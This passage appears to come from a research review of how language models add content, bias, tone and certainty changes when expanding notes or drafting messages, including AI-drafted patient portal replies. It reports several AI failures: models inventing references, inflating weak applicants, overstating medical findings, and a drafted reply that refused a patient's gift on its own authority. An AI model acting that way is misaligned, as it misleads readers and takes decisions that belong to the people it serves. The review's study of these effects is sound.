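The last column is less reliable than it looks. It shows every model adding more free-standing content when polishing a review than when expanding a few criticisms, which is hard to believe. In the paper's counts for the training data, only 0.1% to 0.2% of polished sentences have no human basis, far below the figures in the table. The equivalent figures for expansion are 3% to 4%, close to those in the table. Some of the free-standing additions may therefore be labelling errors, but judge models also often miss additions, so the true share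 could be higher.

In the extraction step, the researchers asked only for weaknesses, which raises another doubt. A full review usually summarises the paper and mentions its strengths too, and neither can be derived from a list of weaknesses. Yet the judge marked fewer than 5% of the expanded sentences as having no human basis. Either the expanded reviews contained little except criticism, or the judge put some of the summary and praise in the middle column.

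The extracted criticisms are also not much like notes, because a reviewer had already written them as finished prose for other people to read. A reviewer's own notes might just say "baselines??". Rough notes like that would probably produce lower support rates, since they contain less that could support the output. The models also had the paper, so they could look up details instead of guessing.

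*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) used summaries in place of notes. A model summarised texts by politicians, then wrote full texts from the summaries in a new session. Short summaries are more like notes than extracted sentences are, but a model wrote them, and the study was designed to detect machine-written text, not to trace what the model added.

Neither design tests whether the additions match what the person meant. InsightTrace could partly test this, because the original reviews exist in full. If a model adds a criticism that the reviewer made elsewhere in the review, it has guessed the reviewer's view correctly. But Zou and colleagues compared the expanded reviews only with the extracted criticisms, so a correct guess counted the same as a wrong one.

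They did examine what kind of information the sentences contained, again with GPT-4o as the labeller.

| Basis of the point | Fully human | Partly human | No human basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic, needs no access to the paper | 18.0% | 29.8% | 44.5% |
| Stated in the paper | 21.9% | 28.5% | 38.6% |
| Inferred from the paper's evidence | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Outside knowledge | 28.0% | 13.0% | 2.7% |
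| Judgement based on experience | 28.9% | 25.3% | 11.1% |

The middle column is more relevant to expansion than the last, which comes mostly from reviews that models wrote without any human criticisms. Well over half of the partly human sentences made a generic point or repeated something in the paper, compared with 40% of the fully human ones. The labels cover whole sentences, including the reviewer's part, so the added parts alone are probably even more generic. A model expanding the notes to Dana has no paper to draw on, so it can add only generic remarks and guesses.

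Zou and colleagues also had three other models judge whether the claims were correct. Among claims specific enough to check, the error rate was 49.3% for expanded reviews, 43.0% for polished ones, 33.8% for the human originals and 25.4% for reviews that models wrote from the paper alone. This ranking deserves little weight, because the judges agreed very poorly about correctness and polishing a review shouldn't raise its error rate by nine points.

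### Patient letters written from discharge letters

Sometimes the task calls for additions. Hospital doctors write discharge letters for other doctors, and patients often can't follow them. In *What's Going On With Me*, Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 turn discharge letters into letters for patients. Two clinicians wrote three discharge letters about invented cases of high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease. GPT-4 produced five patient letters from each, and the same clinicians rated every sentence. They knew exactly what the source letters were meant to convey, but they were not independent judges.

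Of the 860 sentences in the patient letters, 616 (71.6%) took their information from the discharge letter, and 207 (24.1%) contained medical information that GPT-4 had added. The share taken from the discharge letter ranged from 62.7% for kidney disease to 83.1% for high blood pressure. One added sentence explained that a kidney biopsy involves taking a small tissue sample and examining it under a microscope. A rule against adding anything would have excluded that explanation, which a patient might well need.

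The clinicians found 31 medically incorrect sentences, and 22 of these contained information that came only from GPT-4. About 11% of the added sentences they rated for correctness were wrong (22 of 204), about seven times the rate for the other sentences (1.5%, or 9 of 583). One incorrect sentence gave the normal level of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as below 6% instead of below 5.7%.

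Another error was a strengthened claim. A discharge letter reported that an ultrasound of the pancreas showed no signs of a mass, but the patient letter said that doctors had tested the pancreas for "any issues" and found none, which is much more than the ultrasound had ruled out. The clinicians labelled each sentence's information as coming from the discharge letter or from GPT-4. Neither label describes this change well, because the finding came from the discharge letter but GPT-4 overstated it.

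GPT-4 added explanations of its own to the patient letters, but it also dropped some that the clinicians had supplied. The clinicians had included 72 points relevant to patient safety in the discharge letters, and most of the patient letters left out 11 of them. Nine of those 11 were reasons, such as why a patient needs a particular test or drug.

This was closer to rewriting than to expanding notes. The discharge letters averaged 91 short sentences and the patient letters about 57 longer ones, and the prompts asked for plain language. The experiment used only three cases and a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the 24% figure is weak evidence of how much a current model would add to a few bullets. The difference in error rates between added and sourced sentences is more likely to apply there too, because a model has less information to work from when it adds something.

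### Reference letters written from biographies

A model that expands a short biography into a reference letter has to add an opinion of the candidate, and stereotypes may influence that opinion. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, tested this with ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model. They gave the models Wikipedia biographies in male and female versions, with the same career details in both, and collected 10,256 usable letters.

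More of the sentences in the letters for men were *agentic* (presenting the candidate as leading, achieving or acting independently) rather than *communal* (about warmth and helping others). The biographies supported the same claims for both sexes, so the models must have created the difference through what they added, left out or reworded.

Wan and colleagues isolated the additions by using an entailment model to compare each sentence in a letter with the whole biography. They treated any sentence the biography didn't entail as hallucinated. In one pair of letters, the additions praised a woman's "easygoing nature" and called her a joy to be around, while those for a man with the same biography credited his "natural talent".

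Wan and colleagues concluded that the models amplified gender bias in their additions. In letters for women, ChatGPT's additions were significantly less agentic than the full letters, and in letters for men, they were significantly more formal and positive than the full letters.

But these tests don't establish amplification. They were one-sided, so they could detect only lower scores in the additions for women and higher scores for men. Every non-significant result had a p-value of 0.99 or 1.00, which means the difference ran in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's additions were therefore more formal, more positive and less agentic than its full letters for *both* sexes. Stock compliments could explain this, since "a joy to work with" is communal whether it describes a man or a woman. A better test would compare the gap between men and women in the added sentences with the gap in the rest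 of the letters.

The agency scores were also unreliable. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, found that the 2023 classifier was only 66.49% accurate, and trained a replacement that reached 91.69%. They applied it to letters that three models wrote from brief descriptions, such as a name, gender, race and occupation. These letters showed a larger gender gap than the 2023 letters, which served as a stand-in for human-written ones.

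Models wrote the 2023 letters too, so the comparison is between letters based on a brief description and letters based on a biography. The gap was larger when the models had less information, as one would expect if they fill in missing details with stereotypes. But the models also differed, so this is only suggestive.

Telling ChatGPT to avoid bias in reference letters cut Wan and Chang's measure of gender differences from 43.56 to 3.15, where zero means no difference, but the measure for race rose from 8.02 to 51.36.

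When the prompt is only one line, the model adds almost the whole letter. Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (*What's in a Name?*, 2024) collected 1,400 letters from ChatGPT-3.5 using prompts that gave little more than a name and a purpose, such as a research position. Letters for female names contained more communal or doubt-raising language with four of the six prompts. But agentic language favoured men with some prompts and women with others, so the bias did not simply follow the stereotype.

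A more recent test, *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026), found less gender bias. It used ChatGPT-5.0 and 30 pairs of prompts about applicants for training in orthopaedic surgery, named either Hannah or Eric. Agentic words made up 2.11% of Hannah's letters and 2.15% of Eric's, and communal words made up 0.86% and 0.88%.

Apart from the counts of explicitly male and female words, three of 30 measures differed significantly, and chance alone would produce one or two. When the researchers used the name Alex and changed only the pronouns, none of those three differed significantly, but a measure of "prosocial" words did. The study could detect only medium-sized or larger differences. The researchers also counted words across whole letters, so they could have missed a bias confined to a few added sentences.

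The instructions behind a writing tool can matter a great deal. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 write career plans from student biographies that differed only in name and pronouns. They instructed one version of the model to rely on the student's experience and skills and avoid stereotypes, and the other to favour gender-typical careers. They then asked 123 university students to write such plans, either unaided or with one of the two versions.

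| Average share of agentic sentences | Plans about men | Plans about women | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, neutral instructions | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 |
| Model alone, biased instructions | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 |

The gap in the students' own plans was 0.117 without AI, 0.032 with the neutral version and 0.242 with the biased one. So bias in a model's suggestions can carry over into what a person writes. But the researchers planted this bias, and the "neutral" instructions warned against stereotypes, so neither version shows what a model does without guidance.

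Even without gender bias, added praise could make weak candidates look strong. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 3.5 write letters for seven real applicants to a medical training programme, based on qualifications from their personal statements. Eight faculty members rated the quality of these letters and of two human-written letters per applicant, without being told that a model had written some of them.

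On a five-point scale, the human letters averaged 2.85 for weaker applicants and 3.63 for stronger ones. ChatGPT's letters averaged 4.17 and 4.13, so their quality no longer indicated which applicants were stronger. Snedegar and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have inflated the weaker applicants' qualifications. However, they didn't check the letters for unsupported claims, and they asked the faculty to rate the letter, not the candidate, so better prose could explain the scores.

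### Additions that start from a human point

InsightTrace is the best evidence that models mostly extend what a person gave them. Only 3% to 5% of the expanded sentences had no basis in the reviewer's criticisms. Even if the judge missed half of such sentences, they would make up only 6% to 10% of the total.

Logs of real conversations show a similar division of labour. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) analysed 638 logs of people using chatbots for writing, planning, programming and data analysis. A judge model broke each goal into specific requirements and traced who had contributed to them. In the paper's example, the goal is a one-day Manhattan itinerary, and one requirement is a rest stop after lunch.

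People did 75% to 89% of the work of shaping goals, but the models' share grew as the goals became more specific. The researchers also sorted 30 requirements that models had introduced, and 14 of them made a user's broad goal or implied preference concrete. The requirements are decisions about what the output should contain, not factual claims, so they support the general pattern but don't measure how far a text drifts from its notes.

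Models do still invent details unconnected to the input, especially when the genre calls for something the input lacks. The character traits in the reference letters, for example, had no basis in the biographies. The style of the input can also prompt inventions. In *CLEAR* (2025), researchers asked Llama 3.1 to improve people's written arguments, and when a writer had cited references, the model sometimes made up more references.

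An addition may be harder to notice when it extends the writer's own point than when it introduces a new topic. A reviewer who recognises a criticism may read on without noticing the unfamiliar reason that follows it. People can misjudge a model's contribution. When Kim and colleagues showed ten users an analysis of their own conversations, the users' ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale.

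An addition can still be harmful when it starts from something the writer said. The email to Dana has no free-standing additions when scored by sentence, but it blames a vendor that the sender never mentioned.

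## Changes in tone, stance and certainty

An expansion can misrepresent its writer without adding any facts. It can be warmer or more formal than the writer intended, support a different side, or state a claim more or less firmly. In an example from *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026), "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly." Both sentences make the same request, but the first shows a deference customary in Indian professional English, and the second is brisk. Tracing each sentence to its origin, as Zou and colleagues did with peer reviews, would not reveal this change.

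### Measures of tone, stance and certainty

Most measures of tone count words. Abdulhai and colleagues used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a list that links English words to eight emotions, such as trust and fear, and to positive or negative sentiment. A revised text counts as more emotional than the original if a larger share of its words is on the list. Researchers count pronouns, adjectives and contractions in a similar way. Simple counts ignore context, so "I'm not happy about the delay" would score as partly positive.

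A second measure, *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, compares how often each word appears in two texts. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w))

with each sum taken over all words w. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the texts share no words. Changing "may arrive Friday" to "will arrive Friday" gives a divergence of 1/3, because one word in three differs. Changing "sorry it's late" to "apologies, it's late" also gives 1/3. The measure shows how much the wording changed, but not whether the change mattered.

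Researchers can measure certainty by counting hedges such as "may" and "possibly". Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, a study of how doctors edit notes that software has drafted from recorded consultations. Their list has 536 terms, and three reviewers labelled each one as making text more certain, less certain or neither. The most common swap replaced "likely" with "possibly", which weakens a claim but leaves the number of hedges unchanged. The list also includes "or" and "if", which often express no doubt.

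Belem and colleagues showed a judge model two texts and asked which expressed the main finding with more certainty. They asked again with the order reversed and treated contradictory answers as a tie. Agreement among 129 people who made the same comparisons was poor (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's answers correlated better with the average human view than a typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34). Judge models can also label an essay's stance as for, against or neutral.

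### Revisions of finished prose

Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and model revisions of 86 essays on self-driving cars. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, then revised them after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The students' own revisions are a good baseline because they show roughly how the essays would have changed without a model.

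| Change from the first draft | Students | Models, asked for a general revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | Down 40–60% |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | Up 57–90% |
| Positive words | Typically under 5% | Up 37–54% |
| Negative words | Typically under 5% | Up 24–38% |

Positive and negative words both increased, so the models made the essays more emotive, not just more favourable. The paper's introduction overstates this increase as roughly a doubling. The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. Most student revisions had a divergence of 0.2 to 0.3 from the first draft, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's averaged 0.48 and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7.

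Completing and expanding an essay changed the text most. This is expected for completion, because the prompt told the model that it had only the first paragraph and should write the rest. The "minimal" edits also produced large changes, with pronouns down 31–56% and adjectives up 40–87%, but their prompt was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which did not really test light editing.

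The grammar prompt was a better test, and its results depended heavily on whether the models had the expert's comments. On one measure of embedding distance, the average shift with the comments was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Without them, the averages were 0.012 and 0.013. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so some of the changes in meaning may have come from models following the expert's advice. Someone who asks only for a grammar check should expect much smaller shifts, though an occasional claim could be reversed without raising the average much.

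Embedding distance is also weak evidence that meaning changed. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. Average cosine similarity between the rewrites and the originals ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, which van Nuenen took as confirmation that the models had changed the style and kept the content. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model, MiniLM, but interpreted the shifts they found as changes in meaning. Neither interpretation is safe, because embedding distance doesn't show which claims changed, if any.

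In Van Nuenen's word counts, each of the 13 measured features changed in the same direction across all three models when the prompt asked for an improved story. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while emotion words rose by 14%. A phrase such as one writer's "I can't stop crying" tends to become "I cannot stop crying". The models also used fewer causal words such as "because" and more hindsight phrases such as "I now realize", so the narrator seemed to have already made sense of events.

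Pronoun use fell much less than in the student essays. The models and measures differed, but the kind of text probably matters too, since "I" is harder to remove from the story of one's own breakup than from an argument about cars.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by 32%. It more than halved the increase in emotion words but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only about 10–15%. Van Nuenen suggests that such prompts may be better at stopping a model from embellishing than from removing things.

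Notes give a model even less tone to preserve than finished prose does. The seven words to Dana contain no pronouns, contractions or full sentences, so almost all of the email's tone has to come from the model. These studies can show which tone a model tends towards, but they start from finished prose, so they probably understate how much the model affects the tone of an email written from notes.

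### Essays that took no side

In their other experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 people online to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. In the second group, 28 people generated little or none of their essay with the model, and the researchers classed the rest as heavy users. GPT-4o then labelled the stance of each essay.

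The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of a model than among people who wrote without one. This is a relative increase, so a neutral share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%. Pronouns were also about half as frequent in the heavy users' essays. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group did, but they were about as satisfied with them.

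The model probably didn't cause all of the extra neutrality. The paper calls the experiment a randomised controlled trial, but the participants chose how much to use the model. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write, and they might have written a neutral essay anyway. A fair test would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not. The study also can't show that anyone's stance changed, because the questionnaire before the task covered only writing and AI, not participants' views on money.

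The label "neutral" can also be hard to apply. One participant working without a model argued that money can make some people happy if it meets real needs. A judge could reasonably call that answer either neutral or a qualified yes.

The model could still plausibly have had an effect. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, the model's answer began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". Pasting in that answer would probably have produced a neutral essay, but this participant used only the supporting arguments and wrote that money "can certainly lead to happiness".

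Abdulhai and colleagues also compared peer reviews for about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers that each had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to a model. The reviews attributed to a model criticised a paper's clarity less than half as often and praised its reproducibility more than twice as often. They also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, although the study's abstract puts the difference at a full point. Because the reviews covered the same papers, differences between papers can't explain these results, but differences between reviewers could. The comparison also can't show what the reviewers who used a model would have written without it.

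### Certainty and scope

Belem and colleagues provide stronger evidence about certainty because they compared each text directly with its source. When the five models paraphrased single sentences reporting scientific findings, they changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of them. When asked to rewrite the findings as news, they changed 44% to 75%. Published human-written news versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals 24% of the time, though the writers may have had more information and different aims.

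The rates were lower for sentences from radiology reports, at 12.5% to 38%. Belem and colleagues suggest that models have seen similar scientific claims in training and reuse familiar wording, which they can't do with observations about a particular patient. If so, the rate should be lower for a note about Dana's report than for a note about a scientific finding.

Changes in certainty can build up when a model reworks its own text. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Someone who expands notes and then has the draft polished several times could have the same problem. Larger models didn't reliably do better. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed fewer sentences than Claude Haiku 4.5 (56% against 75%), but GPT-5.4 changed about as many as its smallest version.

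A claim can also become too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broadening:

- a claim about the people studied becomes a claim about people in general
- a result in the past tense moves into the present tense
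- a description becomes a recommendation

A trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad conclusions. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained them far more often, and asking for accuracy usually made them even more frequent.

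| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | Same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The difference between the Claude models and the original abstracts was not statistically significant. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current models. Some of the broadening is mild, since many people use the present tense to summarise past research without meaning to extend its findings.

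The task was summarising, where a model can drop details such as doses and time limits to save space. An expansion has room for these details, but only if they are in the notes. Notes also often lack verbs or quantities. "Drug beat placebo, teens" could mean that the drug beat placebo in one trial or that it generally does, and the model has to choose.

Simple fixes have had mixed results. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions when they set the models' randomness to its minimum, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty with a similar setting. In Belem and colleagues' tests, telling models to preserve certainty and giving them two other instructions lowered the share of paraphrases that changed certainty only from 51% to 40%. The remaining changes were about as likely to lower certainty as to raise it.

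People who edit drafts can restore uncertainty that the drafts left out. Zhou and colleagues examined 62,811 sections of clinical notes. In the passages that doctors reworded, 4,803 sections went from no hedges to at least one, while 3,135 lost all their hedges. Nearly 90% of the sections had neither change. This doesn't prove that the drafts were overconfident, because the doctors may have known things that nobody mentioned in the consultation.

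*Style over Substance?* (2026) found that adding hedges to confidently worded versions of 504 research papers lowered the scores from all three model reviewers. A writer whose text will go to such a reviewer might therefore benefit from an expansion that drops "maybe", even if the expansion is less accurate.

### Politeness and regional English

Navneet and colleagues studied features of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English in emails, social media posts and news articles. Five open models with seven or eight billion parameters rewrote the texts to make them "more professional & grammatically correct". The models removed 71.5% of the markers of politeness and social position, such as "kindly" and the Singaporean "lah". They removed 56.3% of grammatical markers, such as "discuss about", and 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary.

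Together, these figures imply that the models removed 53.1% of the markers, but the paper's headline rate is only 10.3%. The headline rate covers three prompts, but that explains little of the gap, since the rate for this prompt alone is 11.6%. The headline rate is probably an average over all 1,490 texts, including those with no markers to remove. There are at least 866 of these, since the collection has only 624 markers.

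Asking the models to preserve cultural voice and regional expressions cut the average loss by 29%. The study used only small models, and no speakers of these varieties judged the results. Some of those speakers would want a model to correct "discuss about" in a job application. But someone who asks for clearer English may not realise they are also giving up a conventional sign of respect. Notes may contain no such sign, so the model would have to choose between "Hello" and "Respected sir" without knowing what the recipient expects.

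### How recipients judge the sender

A recipient may take an added apology or thank-you as evidence of the sender's character. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labelling a message as written with AI help changes this. In the larger of two experiments, 280 people imagined receiving a message from a friend, John, after they had planned a neighbourhood fair together, and rated his warmth from 1 to 7. GPT-4 wrote all the messages, and the labelled and unlabelled versions differed only in the label.

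| Message from John | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem significantly less warm when he gave thanks or apologised, but made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat a labelled message as weaker evidence of character, whether good or bad. The evidence is stronger for good character. John's unlabelled brags and blames scored close to the middle of the scale, so the label had little coldness to reduce. In the smaller experiment, the label made blame seem less typical of a cold person, but that difference wasn't significant either.

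Real messages seldom carry such labels. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports a similar penalty when recipients knew that AI had written a message. When nobody mentioned AI, recipients were not sceptical, and their impressions of the sender were almost the same as for messages written by people. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no penalty even when recipients believed that the sender might have had help from AI.

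Dana would therefore probably take the full apology as the sender's own. The sender would get credit for concern that the model put into words, and Dana might feel misled after learning how the email was written. If the model had made the email colder than the sender intended, Dana would probably blame the sender for that too.

### Tone that the writer wanted

Sometimes the writer intended the added warmth. A person who types "sorry" may feel real regret but have trouble expressing it, so the longer apology is closer to what they meant than the note was. Recipients often make the same guess. When Khadpe and colleagues asked people why John had used AI, the most common explanation, given in 73 of 145 coded responses, was that he needed help finding the right words. Only nine responses suggested that he didn't care.

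*Supporting Without Taking Over*, by Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), tested two versions of a writing tool with 401 people, who either wrote about things they were grateful for or wrote a letter of thanks to a particular person. In one version, GPT-4o suggested the next words. When someone typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it offered "thank you for always being there for me." The other version only asked questions, such as how a friendship had influenced the writer's hobby.

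Most measures of well-being improved with both versions, but no one did the exercise without AI help, so the improvement may have come from the exercise itself. The version with suggested wording increased positive feelings more, and people found it easier to use. The version with questions gave people a stronger sense that the writing was their own, although some writers overlooked the questions.

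People who accepted more of the suggested wording liked the tool better but felt less control over the text. Like the heavy users in the essay experiment, they chose how much to accept, so people who already felt less attached to their own wording may have accepted more.

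## Email and message drafting in use

Many deployed drafting tools write a reply before the sender has typed anything, using only the incoming message and sometimes stored records. If Dana had emailed to ask where the report was, such a tool would have Dana's question but not the seven words about the data problem and Friday, so it would have to guess both the answer and the details.

Patient messaging is the best-documented case. Many clinicians struggle to keep up with the messages patients send through online portals, so hospitals have tried having a model draft the replies. More than 100 health systems use generative AI for this kind of inbox work, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up at Stanford. Software from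 Epic, which makes electronic health records, sent GPT-4 the patient's message, details such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. The clinician saw the draft with the message and could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

A patient's medical record can support details in a drafted reply, but it usually can't show what the clinician wants to say. In an example from *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024), a patient reported that hot flashes had subsided, and GPT-4's draft advised continuing a plant-based diet. The last clinic note had suggested that diet, so the record supported the advice, but only the doctor could say whether it belonged in the reply.

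Another patient wanted to send the doctor a gift basket and asked for an address. The model drafted a refusal on the grounds that a health care provider cannot accept personal gifts. English and colleagues point out that the American Medical Association's code of ethics allows some gifts, so the model had made a decision that should have been the doctor's.

### How many drafts clinicians use

In two reviews with similar findings, AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, and time savings were inconsistent. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, seven of them in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included 35 studies of drafted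 replies.

The reviews share several authors and cover overlapping years, so they aren't independent evidence. All seven live studies in the earlier review used GPT-4 inside Epic's software. Current models are much more capable, but they would still lack information about a particular doctor's preferences, such as whether the doctor wants a gift basket.

Rates of use are hard to compare because researchers count use differently. At Stanford, 162 clinicians used drafts for an average of 20% of the replies for which one was available. That average weights every clinician equally, however many messages they answered. The average clinician used 8.6 drafts and wrote 59.4 replies with a draft available, so clinicians used drafts for about 14% of all such replies. In Colorado, English and colleagues counted 2,596 used drafts out of 21,323 generated, or 12%. Their total may include drafts for messages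 that nobody answered in writing, which would lower the rate.

Hu and colleagues put average use of drafts at no more than 20%, but their table lists one study in which use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after nurses joined. Clinicians in that study used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

The highest overall rate of draft use comes from a Dutch hospital. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* that clinicians started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, or 58%. But by the paper's main measure of shared wording, 302 of those 529 replies kept less than 10% of the draft. The other 227, about a quarter of all replies, kept more. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that some clinicians had clicked the wrong button.

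That measure probably overstates how much clinicians discarded. On a second measure, based on shared words, the 302 replies had a median score of 0.58, compared with 0.16 for replies started from a blank page. Clinicians therefore seem to have kept a fair amount of the draft's vocabulary in many of these replies. Either way, a click on "start with draft" is poor evidence of how much of the draft reached the patient.

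Use also varied widely by job. In primary care at Stanford, it was 44% among pharmacists and 11% among nurses. In the Dutch hospital, neurologists started from the draft in 95% of replies and oncologists in 21%. English and colleagues suggest that staff in different jobs see different messages, with the more complex ones going to doctors. A tool could therefore do well on refill requests and badly on questions that call for judgement, and the average would not show the difference.

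### Longer replies in about the same time

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence about length and time because doctors were randomly assigned to get access at different times. Fifty-two doctors at UC San Diego Health volunteered; 25 got drafts immediately and 27 got them three weeks later. Another 70 doctors in the same departments, who hadn't volunteered, never got them.

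The researchers examined 10,679 replies over nine weeks. Only about 2,300 of these came from doctors who had access at the time, and the rest served as comparisons. With access to drafts:

- the time doctors spent reading before they started a reply rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%)
- the time they spent writing it fell by 5.9%, which was not statistically significant (a fall of 16.6% to a rise of 6.2%)
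- replies became 17.9% longer (10.1% to 26.2%)

In the group with immediate access, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, a small change in absolute terms. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that doctors needed the extra time to read the draft as well as the patient's message, and perhaps to check the draft for invented content.

The growth in length shows up clearly in the medians, which are in characters. Bold figures mark periods in which the group had access.

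| Group | Three weeks before | First three weeks | Next three weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate access | 214 | **304** | **276** |
| Delayed access | 276 | 252 | **287** |
| No access | 210 | 211 | 212 |

Replies got longer in both groups of volunteers when they gained access to drafts and hardly changed among the other doctors, so the drafts very likely caused the increase. These figures include replies that doctors wrote from scratch even though they had a draft. If most of them ignored most drafts, as at Stanford, replies that did start from a draft must have grown by more than the average increase.

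Some of the extra length may be boilerplate. When a doctor started from a draft, the software added a sign-off and a statement that part of the message was automatic and that the doctor had reviewed and edited it. The statement is about 80 characters long, not counting the doctor's name. Tai-Seale and colleagues measured reply length in characters, so this text could account for a noticeable part of the increase.

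Other studies didn't find clear time savings either. At Stanford, the average time from opening a message to sending the reply rose by 11.8 seconds, well within the normal variation. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took less time to write than those who started from a blank page (a median of 74 seconds against 88) but longer to read (53 against 34). Total time was almost the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. Clinicians who started from a draft and then replaced most of it took 171 seconds. Clinicians chose which drafts to use, so these differences could come from the messages rather than the drafts.

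Clinicians may still find editing easier than writing. In surveys at Stanford, their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100 during the pilot, and their exhaustion scores also fell. But the pilot had no comparison group, and only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys.

Doctors in another pilot came to the opposite view. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) report in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* that two of the six primary care doctors withdrew early and the other four all voted against adopting the tool. The doctors said that reviewing and editing drafts added to their mental effort. The tool used the older GPT-3.5 and had no access to clinic notes, so its drafts were probably worse than those at Stanford.

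### What doctors keep and what they rewrite

Tai-Seale and colleagues print some drafts in full beside the replies that doctors sent. One patient's knee pain had improved, but an elbow hurt. The draft said the doctor was glad about the knee, then raised the possibility of an x-ray or physical therapy for the elbow. The doctor kept the sentence about the knee and replaced the rest, writing that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury and that an examination should come first. The reply had 59 words, compared with 103 in the draft.

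In the other case, the reply was slightly longer than the draft (173 words against 160). The patient had asked about several things, including a higher dose of a drug for weight loss. The doctor kept the draft's pleasantries about the Fourth of July, a settled billing problem and the patient's trip to Thailand. But where the draft offered to write the new prescription, the doctor raised concerns about the dose and asked what the patient thought. The draft also promised to review the patient's records, and the doctor changed this to say that the review was done and no tests seemed necessary.

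Both doctors kept the pleasantries and changed the medical content. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when two doctors assessed 201 drafts. The drafts were better at building rapport (strengths in 43%, weaknesses in 17%) than at giving information (strengths in 21%, weaknesses in 44%). One patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft explained blood donation. A model can write a friendly opening from the patient's message alone, but it often needs facts or a decision from the doctor to answer the question.

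The two reviewers would have used at least part of about half the drafts, although 73% of all drafts had some weakness. Among the usable drafts, they would have made major edits to 45% of the replies to general messages and 32% of the replies to clerical messages.

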